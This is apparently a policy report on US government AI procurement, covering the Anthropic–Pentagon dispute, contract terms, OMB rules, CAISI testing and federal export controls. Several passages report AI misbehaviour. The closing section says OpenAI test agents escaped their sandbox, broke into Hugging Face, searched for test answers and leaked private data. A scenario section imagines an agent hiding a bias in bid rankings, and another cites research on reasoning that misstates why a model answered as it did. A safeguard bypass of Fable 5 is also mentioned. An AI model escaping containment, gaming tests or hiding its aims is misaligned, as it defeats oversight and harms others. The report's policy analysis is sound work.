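The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Anthropic didn't meet this definition, that officials had denied it a fair chance to respond, and that they had unlawfully punished it for criticising the government. By then the government had backed away from its claim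 that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

The Washington case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

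Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. He read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even with good motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

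The two courts also focused on different stages in the life of a model. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Both points are correct, but they leave open whether testing would catch a change the vendor made deliberately. Lin noted that the Pentagon hadn't explained in the record why its tests would be inadequate. But a refusal that appears only in rare wartime situations could be hard to find in advance.

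The rulings can be compatible on the two definitions of risk, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict more directly on free speech. Lin found that the government had acted largely because of Anthropic's public criticism, whereas Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The removal was already under way, and on 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was nearly complete for classified work. Other parts of the government have been friendlier to Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist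 despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration that was not entirely aligned, and GSA expanded its deal for Claude in late October.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. The court appears not to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

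### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that democratically accountable officials should set the limits on military power. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military's powers would depend partly on which company had won a contract. Amodei accepted much of this in his public refusal, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

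A related argument is that the military has to know its tools will work when it needs them. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

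Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product can't safely do. An aircraft maker can set a maximum load for a transport plane without interfering in military command. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Amodei's main objection was that Claude made too many mistakes. It is weaker for surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic relied more there on the claim that the law had not kept up with AI. Legislators are better placed than a company to fix that, but until they do, "all lawful uses" may include uses they never considered.

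In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the Pentagon's "all lawful use" demand "highly unusual language". That may be true of AI contracts, but an army doesn't usually need the manufacturer's permission to use a truck it has bought. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon also expects the AI vendor to keep supplying new models, which gives the vendor a continuing role in what the military can do.

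The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in insisting on its terms and buying elsewhere if a vendor refuses. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. The argument does much less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic had offered to leave, so the Pentagon didn't need that ban to regain control of its own systems.

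Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reasoning could also apply to a company that trains a model to decline certain lawful military requests, because that changes the model's design in a way that denies the military a function, whatever the company's motives. The court didn't decide such a case, but a cautious vendor might train fewer refusals into its military models.

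### The terms that other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the department may use its system for those purposes, consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

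OpenAI also says it kept several technical controls:

- It provides the models only through the cloud, and doesn't put them on devices in the field that could be used as autonomous weapons.
- It runs the safety software itself and can update the classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited uses.
- It doesn't supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off".

In theory, this could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic had written prohibitions but couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed them, while OpenAI says its classifiers let it check "independently" that nobody crosses its red lines. But if the contract allows every lawful purpose, OpenAI may have little right to block a lawful use that its classifiers detect. Amodei, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later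 leaked. The published description doesn't show how often the classifiers run or what happens when they flag a use.

These terms may not govern ChatGPT Mil, since OpenAI had announced its plans for GenAI.mil almost three weeks earlier. When that service opened in August, an OpenAI executive told DefenseScoop that it came with "clear safeguards" and "meaningful human judgment", but didn't specify the contract terms.

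The terms Google and xAI accepted are less clear. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access for lawful purposes to any generative AI it bought. Both companies supply GenAI.mil, so they have probably accepted similar wording, but we can't tell from this whether either negotiated technical controls like OpenAI's. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they objected less, but he said this while pressing Anthropic to sign.

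GSA briefly proposed a similar term for civilian agencies. The March draft of its AI clause, released three days after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. In June GSA replaced this with a much narrower licence. According to Crowell & Moring, the new draft would limit agencies to the purposes and scope of work in their contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features.

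An agency that bought a chatbot to summarise public comments could have argued under the March wording that the same licence covered criminal investigations, but the June wording would have required a contract that included that work. GSA moved closer to ordinary commercial terms after vendors objected, while the Pentagon kept its demand. Companies had more bargaining power with GSA because they objected together and GSA had asked for comments. Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon alone, and several competitors were ready to take its place.

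### Whether commercial users got looser terms

The documents in the Anthropic dispute show vendors making exceptions for government customers. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy while keeping a stricter one for businesses, and OpenAI's published terms apply to its agreement with the Pentagon. Neither the court record nor OpenAI's account contains evidence that a vendor loosened its commercial policy as a result, but neither is mainly about commercial policies, so they don't rule it out. A proper test would compare each vendor's public usage policy before and after February 2026 for changes that match the Pentagon's demands.

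If a government customer asks for looser usage policies, a vendor is unlikely to loosen them for everyone, because it can easily write a second policy for government. Changes to trained refusals are more likely to reach other users, unless the vendor keeps a separate model for government. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, and Vincent reported that the Pentagon had begun using other "military-tuned" models. But OpenAI's commercial and FedRAMP versions share the same flagship models, so if a government customer persuaded OpenAI to train fewer refusals into them, private users could get the change too.

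In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects commercial and national security AI to diverge permanently under different rules. He also argues that governments will prefer open-weight models because a vendor can't take them away or impose new policies on them. If he is right, looser military rules would have less effect on commercial products. But the Pentagon already had copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, and it still wanted the contract changed. Holding the weights would protect the Pentagon if a vendor withdrew a model, but the Pentagon would still depend on someone to train the next one.

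So far, the dispute has more clearly affected which vendors companies choose than what those vendors allow. A company like the partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work might prefer to use one model for all its clients. Its private clients could then get a vendor chosen partly because it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, even if that vendor's commercial policy had never changed.

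## Operational and catastrophic risk: what the rules cover

A company that copies the government's chatbot rules is protected only against the harms those rules address. The table shows how well they cover six scenarios. The rules considered are the platforms' own, the security requirements of FedRAMP and the Pentagon, GSA's AI clause, and M-25-21, a White House memo on how agencies use AI.

| Scenario | What could prevent it | What could detect it | What could limit the damage |
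|---|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes secret data into a chatbot | Limits on data types, staff training | Prompt logs | Data separation, the ban on training, deletion |
| A wrong answer decides a benefits claim | Testing before use, human review | Monitoring, user feedback | The claimant's chance to appeal |
| An outsider uses the commercial version to seek help with a biological weapon | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
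| A thief takes the model's weights | Cloud security, for copies that serve the government | Security monitoring of the same copies | Nothing, once the thief has a copy |
| Agents exceed their instructions during the vendor's own testing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing outside government |
| A model pursues a hidden aim inside a government workflow | Testing before use, if it happens to expose the aim | Logs and action summaries, if someone spots a pattern | Access limits, the power to suspend the model |

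### The six scenarios in detail

The rules forbid a Navy officer from copying a paragraph of a classified report into GenAI.mil, but the officer has to recognise that the text is forbidden. The Department of the Interior (2026) explicitly requires its staff to judge how sensitive their data is from a document's markings or by asking for guidance. The rules also keep changing. GenAI.mil's list of forbidden data, for example, has been shrinking.

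The rules work best when an officer pastes secret text into the chatbot by mistake. The log records what the officer pasted and when, and the ban on training makes the text unlikely to resurface in a stranger's chat. However, the log then holds a copy of the secret too, so security staff also have to clean the log.

Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot whether an applicant's part-time wages put her over the income limit for a disability benefit. The chatbot uses last year's limit, and the caseworker rejects the claim. M-25-21 has detailed requirements for AI that decides benefits, but they work only if the agency knows that staff are using AI this way. GSA treats its general chatbot as a basic tier for drafting, summarising and looking up policy, and separates that tier from uses that need heightened oversight. An official told FedScoop that GSA's earlier chatbot was not meant for official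 decisions. A caseworker who quietly uses such a tool to decide a claim is going beyond its intended use, and probably nobody has tested it for that job.

The outsider seeking a biological weapon has a paid commercial account and no connection to any agency, so no government log records the conversation. The only barriers are the refusals the vendor trained into the model, the filters around it, and whatever monitoring the vendor does of commercial accounts. If an agency learned of the danger and suspended its own use of the model, the outsider's account would still work.

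A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the vendor's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the vendor can't monitor that use or shut it off. FedRAMP's controls and the Pentagon's level 5 requirements make it harder to break into the cloud environments that serve the government. But the vendor also keeps copies for its commercial customers and researchers, and stealing any copy is enough. GSA's 72-hour reporting rule probably wouldn't apply to a theft from research computers that held no government data.

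The deployment rules also don't cover a vendor's own tests. OpenAI's agents were in such a test when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and no government user or data was involved. The seven-day notice requirement in GSA's clause wouldn't obviously apply either, because it covers changes that make a model worse or less restrained. A vendor that discovers its agents were always prone to break out of tests hasn't made such a change.

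In the last scenario, a government agency uses an AI agent to rank bids for its contracts. Because of some accident in its training, the agent favours suppliers that use its developer's products. It never refuses an order or opens a forbidden file, but in close contests it finds slightly better reasons to choose those suppliers. Access limits stop it from doing anything beyond ranking bids, and the agency can switch it off, but someone has to notice the bias first.

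### Rules on the place of use and rules on the model

Most of the government's rules apply to the system through which staff use a model. They determine who can log in, what data may enter, who can read the log and where the servers are. These rules don't apply when the same model is used elsewhere. Rules on the model itself cover what it can do, what it refuses and who can obtain its weights. If a vendor trains a model to refuse questions about growing a pathogen, that refusal carries over to every deployment of the model, at least until someone finds a way around it.

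Pasted secrets and mishandled benefits claims happen where the chatbot is used, so the agency can do a lot about them. The risks of a bioweapon, stolen weights or a runaway test depend on the model and arise elsewhere. A biased agent involves both the model and the place where it is used.

Even perfect rules for government deployments would leave most of the risk unaddressed. If 2 million of a vendor's 200 million users are government staff, reviewing every government conversation would cover 1% of users. It would probably cover far less than 1% of would-be attackers, because few of them would choose an account tied to their employer and a smart card.

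These limits are reasonable because an agency is responsible for its own staff, data and decisions. A housing department would not normally regulate what a chemistry student asks ChatGPT. Problems arise if someone treats these rules as a general measure of a model's safety.

### "High-impact AI" in memo M-25-21

The federal policy that comes closest to grading the danger of AI is M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

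- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to programmes such as education, housing, insurance, credit and employment;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including valuable property and information the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

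The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding who keeps a benefit, diagnosing patients and controlling traffic. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary.

Agencies must then follow seven minimum practices, which OMB itself calls "an initial baseline":

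1. Test the AI before deployment.
2. Assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it.
3. Monitor its performance and any harm it causes.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public.

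These are good rules for the rejected disability claim. A test on past claims could have exposed the outdated income limit, and an appeal could correct the decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the practices and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

The weak point is the phrase "principal basis". The use plainly counts as high-impact if the caseworker accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but it may not if she then looked up the limit, because the answer was only one step in the process. The classification could therefore differ between two caseworkers using the same software.

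An agency can run a small pilot without the full set of practices, and its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices. The memo also excludes AI that is part of a national security system. That legal category generally leaves out routine administration, so the memo probably still covers much of the everyday office work on GenAI.mil.

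The memo covers agency decisions about dangerous materials, but not the bioweapon scenario. One of the 15 presumed uses is the "transport, safety, design, development, or use" of hazardous chemicals or biological agents. A government laboratory that relies on a model to decide how to ship a dangerous virus has to follow the seven practices. If a stranger asks the same model how to make that virus more contagious, the category doesn't apply because no agency has made a decision. OMB does list outputs that make it easier for people to cause deliberate harm as a source of risk, but only among risks that can arise from using AI in a decision or action. The memo has no test of a model's most dangerous abilities, no rules for protecting weights and no requirements for how a vendor runs its experiments.

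*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces OMB's policy on agencies' use of AI to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That advocacy led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then to its OMB memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had separate categories for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. The Trump administration replaced them with a single category but kept the basic idea of protecting people from decisions that agencies make with AI.

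### What logs can reveal

Logs can help detect more than carelessness by staff. They would also record an employee's request for help with a pathogen, or an agent's search of files it had no reason to open. Logging therefore helps address catastrophic misuse by the government's own staff, but not by people outside it.

Logs are less helpful for detecting the agent that tilts bids. Suppose it decides only close contests, in which the favoured suppliers should win half the time, and it raises their share to 55%. In 100 contests they would win about 55 instead of 50. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large in more than a third of cases, so no reviewer would notice. Over 2,000 contests they would win about 1,100 instead of 1,000, more than four standard deviations above what chance predicts. To find the bias, an investigator has to combine years of results and think to check whether some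 suppliers win too often. Reading single conversations won't reveal it, and neither will a log that the agency deletes after a month, though the contract awards themselves should still be on file.

An investigator may not be able to learn why an agent acted by reading its stated reasons. GSA's clause acknowledges that an action summary doesn't faithfully explain a model's reasoning, and researchers have found the same problem with the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers in up to 36% of cases. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order and gave plausible reasons for whichever answer they had chosen. In other experiments, models made mistakes in their written steps but still reached the right answer, which suggests that they got there in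 some way they didn't write down.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. For every model tested, the model's explanation of its answer helped to predict how it would behave, and the explanations contained information that an outside observer couldn't get. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* tests whether a model admits that it followed a hint about the answer. All the Claude models tested were more honest about this when the hint was wrong, as were 20 other models. But users can see only a summary of the newer models' reasoning.

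An explanation is useful evidence about how a model usually behaves. The biased agent is the unusual case, and explanations that predict 95% of its rankings could still hide the reason for the rest. A record of actions is more reliable, because an agency can use it to establish that the agent opened a supplier's file, even if it can't establish why. But the system has to keep that record, so Zava suggests that a buyer pull one summary during a pilot and look at what is missing.

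### The seven-day notice and the right to test

GSA's clause goes further than the platforms' rules because two of its terms concern the model itself: the seven-day notice of weakened guardrails and the government's right to run its own tests. These terms are the best evidence that the rules at least partly cover what a model can do.

The notice has a large gap, though, because a vendor has to report a model that becomes more biased, less restrained or worse at its job, but not one that becomes more capable. Suppose an old model refuses 98% of dangerous biology questions and gives vague answers to the rest. Its successor also refuses 98% but answers the rest as an expert would. The successor is far more dangerous, but the vendor owes no notice under this term because the guardrails are as strong as before and the performance has improved.

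Testing could find what the notice misses. The government may set its own tests, so it could ask the successor the same questions and have biologists judge the answers. But this right does little for an agency that has no tests. Zava similarly calls the period for trying a new model "just a countdown" for a buyer without its own set of cases. Few agencies that buy a chatbot for correspondence will employ people who can tell whether it has made a pathogen easier to grow, so they would need a specialist body such as CAISI to judge this for them.

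If a test found something alarming, the agency could suspend the model for its own staff, but this clause wouldn't let it make the vendor withdraw the commercial version. The vendor might withdraw it anyway, since it would know about the danger and would have to explain itself if a catastrophe followed. When government and commercial customers use the same model, this is the most plausible way for a government purchasing rule to reduce catastrophic risk for everyone.

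### Agents with access to government systems

Operational and catastrophic risk were easier to separate when chatbots only produced text. An agent can send messages, change records and run software. If it can also control a dam or release payments, a bad decision could cause a disaster unless an ordinary access rule blocks it.

Suppose an agent can approve payments of up to $10,000 without a person's signature and can process 500 a day. A faulty or hostile agent could misdirect $5 million a day and would need 200 days to reach $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53. If the agency cut the limit to $1,000, the agent would need 2,000 days. The limit works equally well against a software fault, an intruder or a scheming model, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's aims.

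OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes the safety functions of critical infrastructure, the movement of vehicles and robots that could seriously injure people, and cyber or physical attacks that could do the same. For agents in these roles, the government's rules cover part of catastrophic risk, and a private power grid operator would benefit from copying them.

How much protection access permissions provide depends on how narrowly the agency sets them. On GenAI.mil, an assistant inherits its user's permissions, so a junior clerk's assistant can't open a general's files, but the general's assistant can see everything the general can. A person who needs broad access for occasional tasks may not want an agent to have it all day. These limits also apply only to the government's own agents. If a careless company deploys the same model, the model has whatever access that company gives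 it.

### Whether good habits carry over

An organisation that keeps an inventory of its AI systems, rehearses its response to incidents and can switch a model off within minutes is better prepared for a rare disaster, and the same may be true of vendors. Matt Waxman claims that security practices learned for FedRAMP protect all of a company's customers. This is plausible here too, since engineers who get better at spotting intruders may also get better at spotting someone trying to steal model weights.

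How far this goes is mostly conjecture. The skills overlap for preventing the theft of model weights and runaway agents, which is largely computer security work, but much less for biological weapons, where the question is whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory. The Orange Book is also a cautionary example, because vendors spent years on its evaluations and Lipner found that the evaluated products held up no better under attack than others.

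### Frontier safety frameworks and NIST's profile

Other documents directly address the dangers that the deployment rules leave out. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024 as voluntary guidance, covers 12 risks, including information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST suggests that developers plan how to test for these capabilities and for offensive cyber abilities before they build highly capable models. It also suggests a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. But NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence at the time and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems, so the profile contains little about loss of control.

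The leading developers' frameworks are more specific. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment, and at "Critical" it also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and other dangers, and recommends levels of protection for model weights. It also considers the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it or shut it down.

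| Danger | Government chatbot rules | NIST's profile | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Safeguards when an agency relies on AI in its own work with dangerous substances; optional tests | A suggested test plan before development | Tests of the model, with safeguards once it crosses a threshold |
| Cyberattack | Protection of the government's systems and data | Suggested tests of offensive ability, plus security advice | Tests of offensive ability, with safeguards once it crosses a threshold |
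| Loss of control | Access limits, action summaries and the power to suspend | Very little | Thresholds for self-improvement at OpenAI; an early approach to models that resist control at Google DeepMind |

On paper, the developers' own frameworks cover bioweapons and stolen model weights far better than the government's purchasing rules do. But they are weaker in one important way, because the developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests and judges the results. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's framework was already in place when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

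SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that addresses the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The deployment rules cover neither. But the frameworks do almost nothing for the applicant who lost her disability benefit, so a buyer worried about both kinds of harm needs both sets of rules.

### False assurance

Meeting the operational rules could make people pay less attention to catastrophic risk, because they may take "approved for government" as a judgment of the whole product. Buyers may then stop asking questions, managers may spend their safety budget on audits, and legislators may assume that somebody has checked the model for the worst dangers.

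There is evidence for the first part of this. Kuehnert and colleagues found that local agencies relied on security certificates because they had nothing comparable for a model's behaviour. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval of GCC High as a sign that it met federal standards. In both cases, people used an official-looking check in place of information they lacked. But these cases concern data security and the quality of AI products, not decisions about how much to worry about mass casualties.

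The rest is conjecture. None of the evidence about vendors shows one cutting its tests for dangerous capabilities because it had met a government security standard. Private buyers also may not make much difference. A FedRAMP certificate can weaken the pressure on a vendor only if the buyer would otherwise have asked about catastrophic risk and the vendor would have been willing to act on the question. Most hospitals choosing a chatbot would never have asked whether it can help strangers make a nerve agent.

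False assurance seems more likely among people who think about catastrophic risk but don't know what the labels mean. A legislator might hear that the Pentagon has cleared a model for its whole workforce and conclude a new law on dangerous capabilities is unnecessary. Smaller companies that build on someone else's model could make a similar mistake about the federal review. Vague official wording, such as the War Department's "secure for operational use", makes both mistakes easier.

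The effect could also be the opposite. Buyers who get used to asking for evidence about logs may start asking for evidence about the model, and a vendor with a compliance team may find those requests easier to answer. To help settle this, researchers could show two groups of buyers and legislative staff the same description of a chatbot, mention a FedRAMP certificate to only one group, and ask both which dangers they think someone has already tested for.

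## Federal tests for catastrophic risk and their link to the chatbots

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests many of the leading AI models for dangerous abilities, and in June 2026 federal officials held up or interrupted the release of two companies' newest models over fears about hacking. But these officials don't run the government's chatbots, and no published rule requires an agency to wait for their results before giving a model to its staff.

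### CAISI's tests

CAISI is the former AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025. It has tested models before release since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart examined a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured how well the model handled biology research, hacking tasks and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

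AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Google's Gemini had already been on GenAI.mil for almost five months, so the agreement can't have been a condition of joining the platform.

CAISI lost standing in the administration that same spring. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about the new testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who ordered the halt.

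Other buyers lose useful information when CAISI can't publish its findings. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. A hospital choosing a model could use that finding. Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), and his office called on the White House in a 30 June press release to let the publications resume. An unpublished test can still lead a vendor to fix a fault, but a hospital can't tell what the testers found or whether they tested the model.

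### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a second testing process, run mainly by security agencies. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, it works in four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
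3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September, 44 days before the public.

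The order's tests concern only cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify as a covered model. Participation is also voluntary, and the order rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence for developers. Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the homeland security department the lead, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the new group would duplicate work CAISI was already doing.

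*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the administration finished the framework around the start of August, excluded models anyone can download, and classified the process. Outsiders therefore can't see how dangerous a model has to be before the government asks for a delay.

The order does not stop agencies from using a covered model. The designation could even bring the model to them sooner, because Trump also told the homeland security department to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get such models for cyber defence.

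### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department soon showed that the government had a stronger tool than voluntary access. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June the department placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

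The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Officials acted on a report from Amazon that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the method only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same exploit task to other models, they all succeeded, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

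If Anthropic is right, the controls did little to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners, because they could have used the other models. CAISI tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, and CAISI has published nothing that would let outsiders check the claim.

The episode did change the product for all of Fable 5's users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant new ways around them.

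This is a clear case of a federal demand about a catastrophic risk reaching private customers. The demand came from Commerce Department controls on the model itself, not from a rule about government chatbots. The controls could therefore affect every user, and Anthropic couldn't comply by making a separate version for government.

### What CAISI and GSA agreed to measure

CAISI has a direct link to one of the chatbot platforms. On 18 March 2026 it signed an agreement with GSA to help evaluate models on USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), they plan to measure "performance, security, and functionality within real-world user workflows". CAISI is to help write methods for assessing a model before an agency deploys it, and to provide tools for tracking its performance afterwards. GSA also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

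The announcement doesn't mention weapons, offensive hacking or loss of control. "Security" more naturally means protecting the agency that uses the model, and a test of whether a chatbot leaks personnel files would satisfy it. Hansen reported in MeriTalk that GSA described the agreement's goal as helping agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". "Security" could also include some tests relevant to catastrophic risk, such as whether a hidden instruction in a document can take over an agent.

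FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a GSA spokesman didn't answer questions about the agency's current evaluation practices, its scoring or whether it would publish the assessments. As of early December, neither agency appears to have published a checklist or a model assessment under the agreement. CAISI may have given GSA results in private, and the June halt to CAISI's reports could explain part of the silence. There is no public evidence that a CAISI finding has ever kept a model off USAi.

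The agreement could still become important because CAISI's staff know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and GSA's AI clause lets the government run whatever safety tests it chooses. GSA could ask CAISI for those tests without new legislation, but it would have to decide which results should keep a model off the platform.

### GPT-5.6 before the break-in

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models shows how little the two processes have to do with each other. OpenAI had been showing the models to the government for about a month before it began a limited release on 26 June, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved each one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government,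 and it objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a full release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted". But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post from a week earlier in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order rules out a licence, so the official was right that it requires no permission. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

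OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Kelley reported that federal customers got it the next day through the FedRAMP-authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise, under OpenAI's existing certification. The government's tests probably delayed agencies' access by about two weeks, but only because they delayed everyone's. Once OpenAI had decided to release the models, government staff could get them without a separate federal decision on dangerous capabilities.

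### The break-in at Hugging Face

The day after GPT-5.6 reached federal customers, OpenAI's agents began breaking into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet and searched for the test's answers.

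Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the source as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful in the series. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, it said that a research model it never planned to release had driven most of the attack. Sol agents had also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

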